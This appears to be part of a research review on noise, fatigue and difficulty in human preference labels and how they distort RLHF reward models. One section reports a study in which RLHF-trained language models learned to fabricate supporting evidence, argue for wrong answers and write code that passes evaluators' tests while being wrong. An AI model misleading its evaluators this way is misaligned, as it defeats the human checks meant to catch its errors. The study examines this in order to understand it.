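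With five groups, the models assigned 19% of the fastest group and 28% of the slowest to classes with a low scale, and 10% of the fastest and 4% of the slowest to classes with an especially high scale. The groups in between did not follow a smooth trend, but the fastest respondents were clearly not the noisiest. Campbell and colleagues suspect that some of the slowest were doing something else at the same time, but they could not check this because they recorded only clicks.

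Both studies find more noise among people who answer very slowly. Their results for fast answers may differ because most people have bought honey before and can choose it from habit, whereas few have compared wind farms. The honey study compares slow people with fast people, so it cannot show whether one person's choices become noisier when she slows down.

Its simpler models also show why labeling people's choices as random is risky. In a model with one set of tastes and two scale classes, 27% of respondents fell into a class with a scale indistinguishable from zero. But a model with three sets of tastes and a single scale had a log likelihood about 1,300 points higher. One of its three groups, with 30% of respondents, cared mainly about price. A model that assigns everyone the same preference for Danish honey could easily classify these people's choices as random.

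The fastest fifth of respondents would pay about 31 kroner extra for a jar of Danish honey, compared with about 24 for the slowest fifth. Removing fast answers can therefore remove particular tastes along with any noise. Campbell and colleagues designed their approach to keep all respondents in the data.

### Choices with a right answer

In most surveys, researchers can't count a respondent's mistakes because they don't know which option she really prefers. Duffy and Smith (2020), in *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, avoid this problem by using objects whose only valued attribute is the length of a line. Researchers can then identify the best choice by measuring the lines, but the choices involve no trade-offs between attributes.

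In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) kept trade-offs in the choices. They asked people to choose phone plans for an imaginary customer with known data use. The plans differed in two to four kinds of cost, such as the monthly fee and the price of data, and the better plan was the one that saved the customer more money. Each participant made 50 choices, including 10 repeats, and half of the participants could win a bonus that depended on the savings from one of their choices. Each of the 662 problems received 37 answers on average.

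Their measure of how easy two options are to compare is the utility gap divided by the sum of the differences on each attribute, all in units of utility:

R = |V_A − V_B| / Σₖ |βₖ(x_Aₖ − x_Bₖ)|

If plan A costs $30 less than plan B in monthly fees and $10 more for data, the gap is $20, the differences add up to $40, and R is 20/40, or 0.5. If plan A instead costs $110 less in fees and $90 more for data, the gap is still $20 but the differences add up to $200, so R is only 0.1. When one plan is at least as good as the other on every attribute, which economists call dominance, the gap equals the sum of the differences and R reaches its maximum of 1.

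Errors occurred about 5% of the time near dominance and about five times as often at the lowest values of R. The relationship hardly changed when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in value. Entropy could not capture this relationship for pairs, because it is the same for both comparisons in the example, although the theory predicts more mistakes in the second.

The measure also has a simple connection to scale. Call the sum of the differences D. If the probability of choosing the better plan follows a logit curve in c·R, where c is a constant, the result is a heteroscedastic logit with

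μ = c / D

Doubling every difference between two options then doubles the gap and halves the scale, so the choice becomes no easier and a survey designer gains nothing from wider attribute levels. Shubatt and Yang use a more flexible curve, with a separate parameter for errors when one option dominates the other.

They found similar patterns in choices between lotteries and between payments at different dates. For the dated payments, the error rate rose from about 5% to 50% as R fell. But an "error" here means a choice that goes against a fitted discount rate, so this result again depends on a preference model. The phone plans avoid that problem, but choosing between them is partly arithmetic, which is a different difficulty from a tenant's in deciding how much a shorter commute is worth to her.

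Enke and Shubatt also used arithmetic problems, but to predict noise in ordinary choices. They showed 1,148 people a total of 2,220 sets of lotteries and asked which lottery in each set would have the highest average payout if a computer ran it many times. A correct answer could earn $10 whether the average payouts were nearly equal or far apart. If people budget their effort, we would expect them to work harder on some problems than on others, and the fixed bonus removed one reason to do so.

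They built an index of complexity from the error rates. It includes the difference in average payout, the number of possible outcomes and whether one lottery dominates, but the strongest predictor is what they call excess dissimilarity. This is the average absolute difference between the two lotteries' outcomes, lined up from worst to best, minus the difference in average payout. For example, suppose one lottery pays $20 or nothing with equal probability, and the other pays $9 for certain. The outcomes differ by $9 in the bad half and $11 in the good half, an average of $10. The average payouts differ by $1, so excess dissimilarity is $9. If the second lottery instead pays $18 or nothing with equal probability, the average payouts still differ by $1, but excess dissimilarity is zero because the first lottery is never worse.

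They then applied the index to nearly a million ordinary lottery choices that other researchers had collected, and to choices they had collected themselves. Letting the noise in a logit depend on complexity improved the fit by 14%, which was more than they gained from all the components of prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice. They also show how such noise can be mistaken for a preference. Extra noise pushes the share of people who choose a risky lottery over a safe payment towards 50%, so people seem to dislike risk when the lottery is better and to like it when the safe payment is better.

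### The same question twice

A wrong answer does not have to be a noisy one. Someone who always picks the phone plan with the lowest monthly fee will make many mistakes, and will make the same ones again next week. Repeated questions help to distinguish such a rule from noise. If a person chooses A with probability P each time, independently, her two answers differ with probability

2P(1 − P)

Suppose 27% of the answers to a problem are wrong. If everyone has a 27% chance of erring each time, 39% of people will change their answer when they see the problem again. If instead 27% of people always get it wrong and the rest always get it right, nobody will change their answer.

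For lotteries, much of the difficulty shows up as noise. The correlation between Enke and Shubatt's index and the rate at which people contradicted themselves on repeated problems was 0.56. The rate of contradictions and the rate of choosing the lottery with the lower average payout both rose by 35 to 39 percentage points from the least to the most complex problems. In the large data set, the repeats followed immediately, so people could often remember their first answer, and the contradictions may understate the noise. Shubatt and Yang spread their repeats at random through the session and found that contradictions were also more than four times as common for the hardest phone plans as for the easiest.

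Repeated questions do not need a right answer, which makes them useful for studying tastes. But they cannot show that a respondent is paying attention, because someone who always clicks on the left will give the same answer every time if the options stay in the same positions.

### Lower scale or lapses

Even when it is clear that someone puts in little effort, there are two ways to model it. She may judge every pair less precisely, which is a lower scale. Or she may judge most pairs normally and lapse on the rest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use the second model for annotators, the people who compare AI responses to produce training data for reward models. An annotator gives a comparison her full attention with probability η, which they call her commitment, and otherwise picks a response at random. If her careful answers follow a logit with a scale of 1, then

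P(A over B) = η·σ(gap) + (1 − η)/2, where σ(gap) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

The table shows how often each kind of annotator picks the better response.

| Utility gap | Always careful, scale 1 | Scale 0.5 | Lapses, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 59% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 66% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 77% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 84% |
| 8 | Over 99% | 98% | 85% |

A lower scale flattens the whole curve, but accuracy can still be high if the gap is large enough. Lapses limit accuracy to (1 + η)/2, or 85% here, however obvious the answer is.

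Easy questions are therefore the best way to tell the two apart. In 50 comparisons at a gap of 8, the first annotator would make about one mistake and the second seven or eight. At a gap of 0.5, a researcher would need roughly 3,500 answers to distinguish 56% from 59% reliably, and would also have to know the gap very precisely.

Many people probably both lapse and judge imprecisely. In that case, η can be estimated from the very easy questions, where an accuracy of a implies η = 2a − 1, and harder questions with known gaps can be used to estimate the scale of the remaining answers. For the phone plans, the 5% error rate near dominance would mean that people made one choice in ten at random, or fewer if some of the errors came from misreading a price.

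Comparisons of AI responses rarely have an agreed right answer, so Liu and colleagues consider how to check an annotator against an expert. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers response A, and pₑ the same probability for the expert. They agree with probability

½ + 2η(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

If both probabilities are 0.6, a fully committed annotator agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one with η = 0.7 agrees 51% of the time. If both are 0.95, the rates are 90% and 78%. Close comparisons therefore provide almost no information about commitment. Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels even an ideal test would need, using reward models as a stand-in for true preferences in some of the data sets. For three of their four data sets, the test needed 100 to 500 labels per annotator to reduce the risk of misjudging her to a reasonable level. The fourth, in which most preferences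 were clear, needed far fewer.

They propose giving the annotator some comparisons twice instead. In their model, her two answers agree with probability

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for the fact that even a careful person sometimes changes her mind. The advantage is that differences in taste between annotators no longer matter. But agreement reveals only the product η(1 − δ), much as choices reveal only the product of scale and utility gap. An agreement rate of 85% fits an annotator with η = 0.7 who never changes her mind when careful, and equally one who is always careful with δ = 0.3.

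Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small. But if careful answers vary as the logit predicts, δ is 0.07 at a gap of 4 and 0.94 at a gap of 0.5, so a careful annotator who sees close comparisons twice will look careless. Contradictions also increased sharply with complexity in the lottery experiments, which suggests that δ is not constant. The formula also assumes that the annotator pays the same attention both times. If she lapses independently on each occasion, η² replaces η, and 85% agreement with δ = 0 implies a commitment of 0.84 instead of 0.7.

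Repeating easy comparisons reduces the first problem because δ is close to zero for them. But this measures commitment only on easy comparisons, and Liu and colleagues assume that η is the same for all of them. An annotator who reads two short answers carefully may still choose at random when comparing two long proofs.

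## Fatigue and learning in long annotation sessions

Most of the surveys in which scale held steady had no more than 20 tasks. An annotator who compares AI responses may make hundreds of judgements in a week, and each may require reading two long texts. She works for pay, takes breaks, can leave, and knows that some of her answers may be checked. The long texts and hours should tire her more than a survey would, while breaks and the freedom to leave should reduce her fatigue, but the surveys can't show which effect is larger.

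### Crowd workers over weeks and months

The longest records come from crowdsourcing platforms, where people do short online tasks for small payments. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million labels that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers produced for a collection of images. Some workers described parts of an image, some wrote questions and answers about images, and some checked other people's answers. In each group, the busiest fifth did about 90% of the work. The busiest 1% of the people describing images each worked an estimated 45 eight-hour days.

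The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks. A majority vote among workers decided what counted as correct.

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The checkers' work is the closest to making choices, because each check is a yes or a no. Their accuracy rose by a point from 88%, while the time per check dropped from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. If their scale had halved, a logit model would predict a fall in accuracy to about 73%. One hundred of these tasks contain 5,000 votes. If workers tired as fast as respondents in the Dutch meal survey, practically none would still be paying attention after that many. Workers evidently recover between sessions, or stop before they get that tired.

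Annotators can put in less effort without lowering their measured accuracy. People describing images used slightly less varied language as they went on, and about 7% mostly wrote generic phrases that fit almost any picture. Similarly, an annotator who always prefers the longer response might agree with the majority quite often.

Hata and colleagues measured time as a percentage of all the tasks a worker ever did, so the curve would look flat even if a worker's scale fell every evening and recovered overnight. They also left out people who quit before 100 tasks, and none of the tasks involved reading long texts.

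In a separate experiment, 1,134 workers each had a randomly assigned acceptance threshold of either 70% or 96%, and some could see their current score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The threshold mainly affected who kept working. Of the 267 workers who had to reach 96% and could see their score, 200 stopped once their score fell below the threshold.

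This kind of selection can look like learning. Suppose half the annotators have a scale of 1 and half a scale of 0.6, and a quality check removes the second half. On pairs with a utility gap of 1.5, the group's estimated scale rises from 0.78 to 1, although nobody has become more consistent. Comparisons of early and late labels should therefore use the same annotators for both.

### Order effects in labels and ratings

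A label can depend on the previous item as well as on how long the annotator has been working. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested for this in several data sets in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*. In one, workers rated how well 100 translated sentences conveyed the original meaning. Reliable workers' ratings were biased towards the rating of the previous sentence. The coefficient on that previous rating was 0.044 in the first third of the sequence, 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last, so practice seems to have steadied their standards. For workers whose ratings failed the quality checks, it was about 0.2 throughout.

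The opposite happened when workers had to say which of two events came first. Reliable workers were less likely to repeat the answer they had just given, perhaps because they expected the answers to alternate. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a similar effect in one annotator, who noticed that she tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row.

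In translation ratings studied by Mathur and colleagues, a sentence scored 0.18 standard deviations higher when it followed a highly rated sentence than when it followed a poorly rated one. Averaging the ratings of 15 workers still left a difference of 0.12, because everyone saw the sentences in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker, which turns the bias into independent noise. Side-by-side comparisons may be less affected, since a change in the annotator's standards applies to both responses, but the study did not test them.

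Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, studied how a tweet's position in a batch affects its label. They had 908 Americans each label a batch of 50 tweets as hateful or not and as offensive or not. Annotators were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it offensive.

Growing noise alone does not explain both results. The fitted coefficients imply that annotators called about 30% of the tweets hateful and 56% offensive. Noise should pull both figures towards 50%, but the share of hateful labels moved further away. Tired or bored annotators may instead have answered "no" more often because it was easier. When annotators compare two responses, the easy answer might be the one on the left. If software places the responses at random, choosing the left one out of habit adds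 noise but favours neither response.

The evidence is weaker than one would expect from 44,550 labels. All 15 annotators of a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so each of the 3,000 tweets appeared at only one position. The published standard errors match those for 44,550 independent labels, so they are probably too small. Beck and colleagues caution that failed randomisation could have produced the decline.

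### Recent records of time and repeated judgements

Public data on AI responses rarely allow even this much analysis. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the more widely used data sets for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model guides the training of a language model, lack the repeated items or time records needed for it. In one case where repeats do exist, an annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These scores show that the annotator's ratings were unstable, but not whether they became less stable during a session.

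In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of stories within a week, making six judgements per pair. Each story was about 450 words long. The annotators' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, and the researchers describe each person's pace as stable. Three of the seven reported fatigue. One thought it would have changed her answers, and the other two answered "maybe". The stable pace does not rule out an effect of fatigue, because a tired reader can spend the same time on a pair and take in less.

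*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that annotation quality declined over long sessions of side-by-side comparisons, though less with the labelling format it proposes. Each format had only five annotators, so one or two people could account for the difference.

A much larger decline appears in sentiment labels for tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students through seven batches of 500 tweets. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which could mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Faster labeling does not explain the decline, since the students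 sped up mostly before agreement fell.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first and last labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the delays to deadlines and exams later in the term. But about 900 tweets fell into the one-minute group, so the students must have labelled the same tweets at nearly the same time for long stretches. The software hid their labels from one another, but if they talked while working, the early agreement was inflated and the later decline is weaker evidence of fatigue.

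Hidden repeats give a better measure of one person's consistency. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked phrases they found annoying in research papers, and each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One annotator gave the same label both times for 61 items, and the other for 67. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the items. The other's jumped between two batches labelled on different days but was flat within each, so the day mattered more for her than an item's position in the batch.

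Repeated comparisons also show how much inconsistency to expect without fatigue. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same AI responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same one in 68% of 75 cases. Ignoring ties, people would be expected to repeat their choices at this rate if they independently picked the better response 80% of the time on each occasion. Finding 68% agreement between the start and end of a session therefore would not show that anyone had tired.

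### Growing noise and changing preferences

Working conditions could also change which responses annotators prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, come to favour responses that comfort and validate the user. Their paper presents this hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no results. Most of the evidence of strain they cite comes from content moderation, and they say direct evidence from preference comparisons is limited.

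In their model, if a fraction f of the labels comes from people under strain, and strain changes the probability of choosing a response by δ, the overall probability changes by f·δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, two equally good responses split 53 to 47 instead of evenly, and a reward model learns a score difference of 0.12. More labels make this estimate more precise but do not bring it to zero.

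Growing noise, by contrast, moves every choice probability towards 50% without favouring either response. The next table compares the two effects by showing how often annotators choose the warmer of two responses if their scale falls from 1 to 0.8, and if the scale stays at 1 but the utility of warmth rises by 0.3.

| Warmer response is | Early | Late, lower scale | Late, warmth valued more |
|---|---|---|---|
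| Better by 1.5 | 82% | 77% | 86% |
| Equally good | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| Worse by 1.5 | 18% | 23% | 23% |

Checking only pairs in which the warmer response is worse cannot distinguish noise from a change in preference, because both produce 23%. A project also needs pairs in which the two responses are equally good or the warmer one is better.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also warn that annotators who share an employer and working conditions may change together. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much statistical precision as 48 independent people. The 0.1 is illustrative because nobody has measured the correlation for this kind of work. The pilot that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose would only test whether certain features of emotional style can be measured reliably in three versions of an open model. Testing whether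 strain changes annotators' preferences would require individual records or a controlled experiment. Existing data sets often have timestamps but usually lack time on task, breaks and workload.

### Pooling early and late labels

Even if preferences stay the same, growing noise affects what a reward model learns. Suppose annotators make half their judgements at scale 1 and half at scale 0.5, and the model treats all the labels alike. For a pair with a utility gap of 2, they choose the better response 88.1% of the time early and 73.1% late, or 80.6% overall. The model looks for the score difference that produces 80.6% at a constant scale of 1:

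ln(0.806 / 0.194) = 1.42

| True gap | Early | Late | Pooled | Learned gap | Learned gap as share of true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 56.2% | 59.2% | 0.37 | 75% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 74% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 80.6% | 1.42 | 71% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 93.1% | 2.61 | 65% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 99.1% | 4.68 | 59% |

For small gaps, the model learns about three quarters of the true gap, which is the average of the two scales. For large gaps, the share approaches one half, because nearly all the mistakes come from the late labels and the logit is very sensitive to rare mistakes.

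Halving the scale is a severe assumption, and nothing in Hata and colleagues' data suggests a change that large. If the scale instead falls to 0.8 late in the session, the model learns a gap of 2 as 1.79 and a gap of 4 as 3.53.

If each annotator sees the pairs in a separate random order, every pair is equally likely to appear early or late. The compression then follows the same curve for every pair, so the gaps keep their ranking by size, including ties, although differences between large gaps shrink the most.

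Sorting the work by topic can let fatigue distort the scores of one topic relative to another. Suppose everyone compares answers about cooking first and answers about law afterwards, and the scale falls from 1 to 0.5 between them. A true gap of 2 then becomes 2 for cooking but 1 for law. A language model trained on these scores would be rewarded half as much for improving a legal answer as for an equal improvement to a recipe. Giving everyone the same order causes a similar problem, even if that order was originally random, because the same pairs always come last. Sorting from easy to hard is worse, because the hard pairs may already have a lower scale and are also judged by tired annotators.

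### Measuring position with anchor comparisons

The effect of position in a session is easier to measure than the effect of difficulty because a project can show the same prompt and pair of responses early to some annotators and late to others. If the project assigns annotators to these two groups at random, the groups have the same tastes on average.

Suppose annotators choose the better of two responses 82% of the time early in a session and 77% of the time late in it. The log odds fall from 1.5 to 1.2. If only the noise has changed, the late scale is 0.8 times the early one, whatever the true gap between the responses is, and other pairs should give the same ratio. If instead the log odds of choosing the warmer response rise by about the same amount in every pair, the annotators' preferences have changed.

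Comparisons repeated for this purpose are called anchor comparisons. The number of judgements needed at each position, for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, is approximately

n = 2.8² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the early and late probabilities of choosing the better response. For a gap of 1.5 and a fall in scale from 1 to 0.8, they are 0.818 and 0.769, and n is about 1,065. The number depends heavily on the gap:

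| Gap of the anchor pairs | Early | Late | Judgements needed at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 59.9% | 6,600 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 69.0% | 1,900 |
| 1.5 | 81.8% | 76.9% | 1,065 |
| 2.5 | 92.4% | 88.1% | 730 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 96.1% | 970 |

Pairs with a clear but not overwhelming winner are therefore the best anchors for measuring noise. A few very easy pairs still help detect lapses, and near-ties help detect changes in preference.

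The formula assumes independent judgements. In practice, a project might use 107 annotators, each judging ten anchors near the start of a session and ten near the end. Each annotator would see a pair only once, so that she could not repeat a remembered answer, and pairs would be randomly assigned to the start or the end. Because the same people judge at both positions, lasting differences between them mostly cancel out. But people also differ in how much they tire, so the project would need somewhat more than 1,065 judgements per position.

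The 2,130 judgements would take about 68 hours at 1.92 minutes each, the median for comparative judgements in *JudgmentBench* (2026), or about 185 hours at the 5.2 minutes that the students needed for a pair of stories. A large project can spend this much time, especially since the anchors also serve as training data, but a project with seven annotators can't.

A study could instead use duplicates like those of Liu and colleagues, showing one pair twice early in the session and another twice late. But detecting the same fall in scale at a gap of 1.5 takes about 1,040 repeated pairs at each position, nearly twice as many judgements.

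A project that has randomised and recorded the order of its pairs can first use its existing labels to check for changes over a session. It trains a reward model on some annotators' labels, then uses all the remaining labels to measure how often the model's predictions match other annotators' early and late choices. Every position contains the same mixture of pairs, so a fall in agreement points to more noise or changed preferences. Anchors can then help to distinguish between the two.

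### Breaks, session limits and position terms

The evidence for breaks is mainly about how long people keep working. *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) tested short breaks with a comic or a small gamble in three kinds of task. Each combination of task and break condition, including no break, had 30 workers. For rating Wikipedia articles, the fitted coefficients imply that workers who got comics did about 4.6 times as many tasks as those without breaks. In quick image tasks, the gamble roughly halved the number of tasks workers did. Accuracy did not change significantly.

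Breaks may still be worth having for the annotators' sake, and a modest effect on accuracy could easily go undetected in groups of 30. But a break that keeps people working longer increases the share of labels made late in a session, so it does not necessarily reduce the noise in the data as a whole.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to sessions of different lengths and compared their consistency, so there is no good basis for a particular limit, such as two hours or 100 comparisons. The crowd-work data are evidence against replacing experienced annotators just because they have done a lot of work. A worker's accuracy on her first five tasks predicted her accuracy at the end to within 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 for a guess based on the average worker. For long texts, a project would have to use its own anchors to find the limit.

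The evidence for using warm-up items is stronger. Carry-over between translation ratings was strongest in the first third of the sequence, and Hata and colleagues saw a brief learning curve over the first few tasks. Ten practice comparisons would add 5% to a session of 200. Discarding the first third of the real labels would be excessive, since the carry-over was small even there.

Discarding late labels also loses information. The information that one label gives about a utility gap is μ²·p(1 − p), from the expression for precision used for survey designs. At a gap of 1, a label at scale 0.5 gives about 30% as much information as one at scale 1. If the late half of the labels are at scale 0.5 and the rest are at scale 1, dropping the late half loses 23% of the total information. If the late scale is 0.8, the loss is 41%.

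A better solution is to keep the labels and include position in the model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μₜ(s_A − s_B))), with μₜ = exp(γt)

Here t is the number of comparisons the annotator has already made in the session, and s is the score of a response in units of the noise at the start. If γ is negative, late labels count for less in training and the scores are no longer compressed. In the example with scales of 1 and 0.5, a model with the correct scales would learn the gap of 2 as 2 instead of 1.42. This correction requires the project to record each label's position and randomise the order. In batches sorted by topic, a topic's small utility gaps could look like fatigue.

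The position term also assumes that everyone tires at the same rate, but in the Dutch survey most people did not tire and a few began answering at random. If annotators have made enough judgements, the model can estimate γ separately for each person, pulling uncertain estimates towards the group average. Even then, the model cannot correct for a change in preferences, because rescaling the score difference never changes which response scores higher.

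## Hard prompts and the size of learned reward gaps

A project can measure how position affects noise by randomising when annotators see each comparison, but it can't randomise how hard a prompt is, because a different prompt comes with different responses. Suppose annotators choose the better response 88% of the time for recipes and 73% of the time for legal questions. A reward model trained on these choices will learn smaller score differences between responses to the legal questions. Whether that is a mistake depends on why the legal questions are hard.

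### Four kinds of hard prompt

The two responses may be almost equally good. They may be long or technical and take more effort to check than the annotator gives. Annotators may disagree about what a good response is, as on many political questions. Or one response may contain errors that most annotators find convincing.

The table gives an invented example of each. In the split case, 60% of annotators favour one response by a gap of 2, and 40% favour the other by the same gap. "Better" here means the response the majority favours. In the last case, the better response is ahead by 2, but persuasive errors make the other one look better by 1.

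| Why the prompt is hard | Gap | Scale | Choose the better response | Same annotator repeats her choice | Choose the better response if scale doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal quality | 0.2 | 1 | 55% | 50% | 60% |
| Costly to check | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 61% | 88% |
| Values differ | 2 or −2 | 1 | 58% | 79% | 60% |
| Annotators misled | 2, seen as −1 | 1 | 27% | 61% | 12% |

Of the reasons a prompt can be hard, only the effort of checking responses changes just the scale of the reward gap. When two responses are nearly tied, a small score difference is correct. When annotators' values differ, no single gap describes them all, and a score difference near zero hides the fact that most of them have a clear preference. Near-ties and split values both produce choices close to even, but we can distinguish them by repeating comparisons without telling annotators, because those with clear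 preferences usually give the same answer again. When errors mislead annotators, reducing noise makes the labels worse.

Even laborious checking changes only the scale if annotators keep judging by the same qualities. But an annotator who can't follow either of two proofs may choose the one with tidier formatting. Her taste weights have then changed, as they did for the shoppers who fell back on brand and sweetness.

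### Annotators who are reliably misled

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes wrong outputs harder to detect. In one task, a language model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other task, students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

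| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgements before RLHF | After | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from general chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly increased how often the outputs were correct, but it raised the share that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points. The trained models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence, to argue more consistently for wrong answers, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people tend to try. Less effort by evaluators doesn't explain the rise in approval. They used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after training, and for the programs they spent slightly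 longer (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

A heteroscedastic logit with the right utilities cannot produce an error rate of 58.5%, because lowering the scale raises the error rate towards 50% but never past it. Extra labels don't help. If five evaluators independently judged a question on which each had a 58.5% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong 66% of the time.

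Such an average probably mixes questions that people judged well with others on which nearly everyone was misled. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness in training, the wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

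### Why more labels do not reveal a prompt's scale

For costly checking, let each prompt x have its own scale μₓ. A standard reward model assumes a constant scale of 1, so it fits the annotators' choices when

s_A − s_B = μₓ(V_A − V_B)

A reward gap of 2 at scale 0.5 and a gap of 1 at scale 1 both give a 73% chance that a labeler picks the higher-reward response, so the reward model learns a difference of 1 in both cases. Ten thousand more labels of the same pair would only bring the estimate closer to 1. Adding a third and fourth response to the prompt doesn't help separate the gap from the scale, because μₓ multiplies all the gaps between responses to that prompt.

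*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) models annotator ability as β, which acts as the scale, and the quality of responses to a prompt as normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The share of correct labels then depends only on the product βσ. It is 67.5% when the product is 1 and 77.8% when it is 2. An observed share of 67.5% could therefore come from capable annotators comparing similar responses or from weaker annotators comparing more varied ones.

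Real reward models are neural networks that use the same parameters for every prompt, so what they learn from recipes affects the scores of legal answers. But the prompt is also part of the input, so if choices about legal answers are consistently noisier, the network can fit the data better by shrinking all the reward gaps on legal prompts. Nothing in ordinary training discourages this.

### Evidence that can separate scale from gap

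One solution is to assume that some quality is worth the same for every kind of prompt. For example, if two responses differ only in one factual error, and annotators choose the error-free one 88% of the time for recipes and 73% for legal questions, the log odds are about 2 and 1. The legal scale is then half the recipe scale, provided an error is equally bad in both. If an error is twice as bad in legal advice, the legal scale is a quarter of the recipe scale. A project that measures several such qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and completeness, can at least check whether all their weights shrink by the same factor.

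A lawyer with plenty of time can check the answers, establish which response is right, and expose misleading errors that no analysis of the original labels could detect. But this check doesn't measure how much better that response is.

A project could also vary the effort on the same pair of responses by randomly giving some annotators three minutes and others thirty. If 73% of the first group and 88% of the second choose the better response, the extra time has doubled the scale. If the majorities of the two groups choose different responses, the first group was probably misled. If both groups split nearly evenly, the responses are probably about equally good or the annotators' values differ. To compare reward gaps between prompts, the project must still assume that thirty minutes produces the same scale for a recipe as for a legal answer.

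Comparisons between responses to different prompts require a weaker assumption. Sun and colleagues favour such comparisons for another reason: quality differs more between responses to different prompts, so annotators pick the better one more often. But they also bear on scale. Let A and B be two recipes and C and D two legal answers, with A and C the better ones. Every comparison of a recipe with a legal answer involves one easy and one hard text, so its scale m may be about the same whichever two are chosen. In that case,

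log odds(A over C) − log odds(B over C) = m(V_A − V_B)

log odds(A over D) − log odds(A over C) = m(V_C − V_D)

Dividing one difference by the other removes m and leaves the ratio of the two gaps. For example, if A ties with C, A beats D 77% of the time and B beats C 23% of the time, both differences are 1.2 and the gaps are equal. A general liking for recipes cancels out. However, the method requires annotators to compare a recipe's quality with a legal answer's, which many may find odd.

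### What compressed gaps do to the trained model

After training the reward model, a developer uses it to train a language model, called the policy. A common objective rewards high scores and penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point:

average score − b · (average of ln(π/π₀))

Here π₀ is the probability with which the starting model gives a response, π is the policy's probability, and b is the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from response B to response A must not change the objective, so

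s_A − b·ln(π_A/π₀_A) = s_B − b·ln(π_B/π₀_B)

Rearranging gives

π_A/π_B = (π₀_A/π₀_B) · exp((s_A − s_B)/b)

The odds of A over B therefore depend exponentially on the score difference. At b = 0.5, a gap of 2 multiplies these odds by exp(4), or about 55. If the reward model has learned a gap of 1 instead of 2, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4. Suppose the starting model gives the better answer, A, 10% of the time and B 90%. After training, it would give A 86% of the time with the true gap but only 45% with the smaller, learned one.

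If the gaps on all prompts shrank by half, the developer could compensate by halving b. But if only the legal gaps shrink, no single b suits both legal and recipe prompts. Setting b to 0.25 restores the factor of 55 for legal answers but raises the factor for recipes from 55 to almost 3,000, so the penalty restrains recipe answers much less.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. That is true for some uses, such as best-of-n sampling, where a developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Multiplying all the scores for that prompt by a positive number doesn't change which one is kept. With the penalised objective, the size of the gap between two scores matters as well as its sign.

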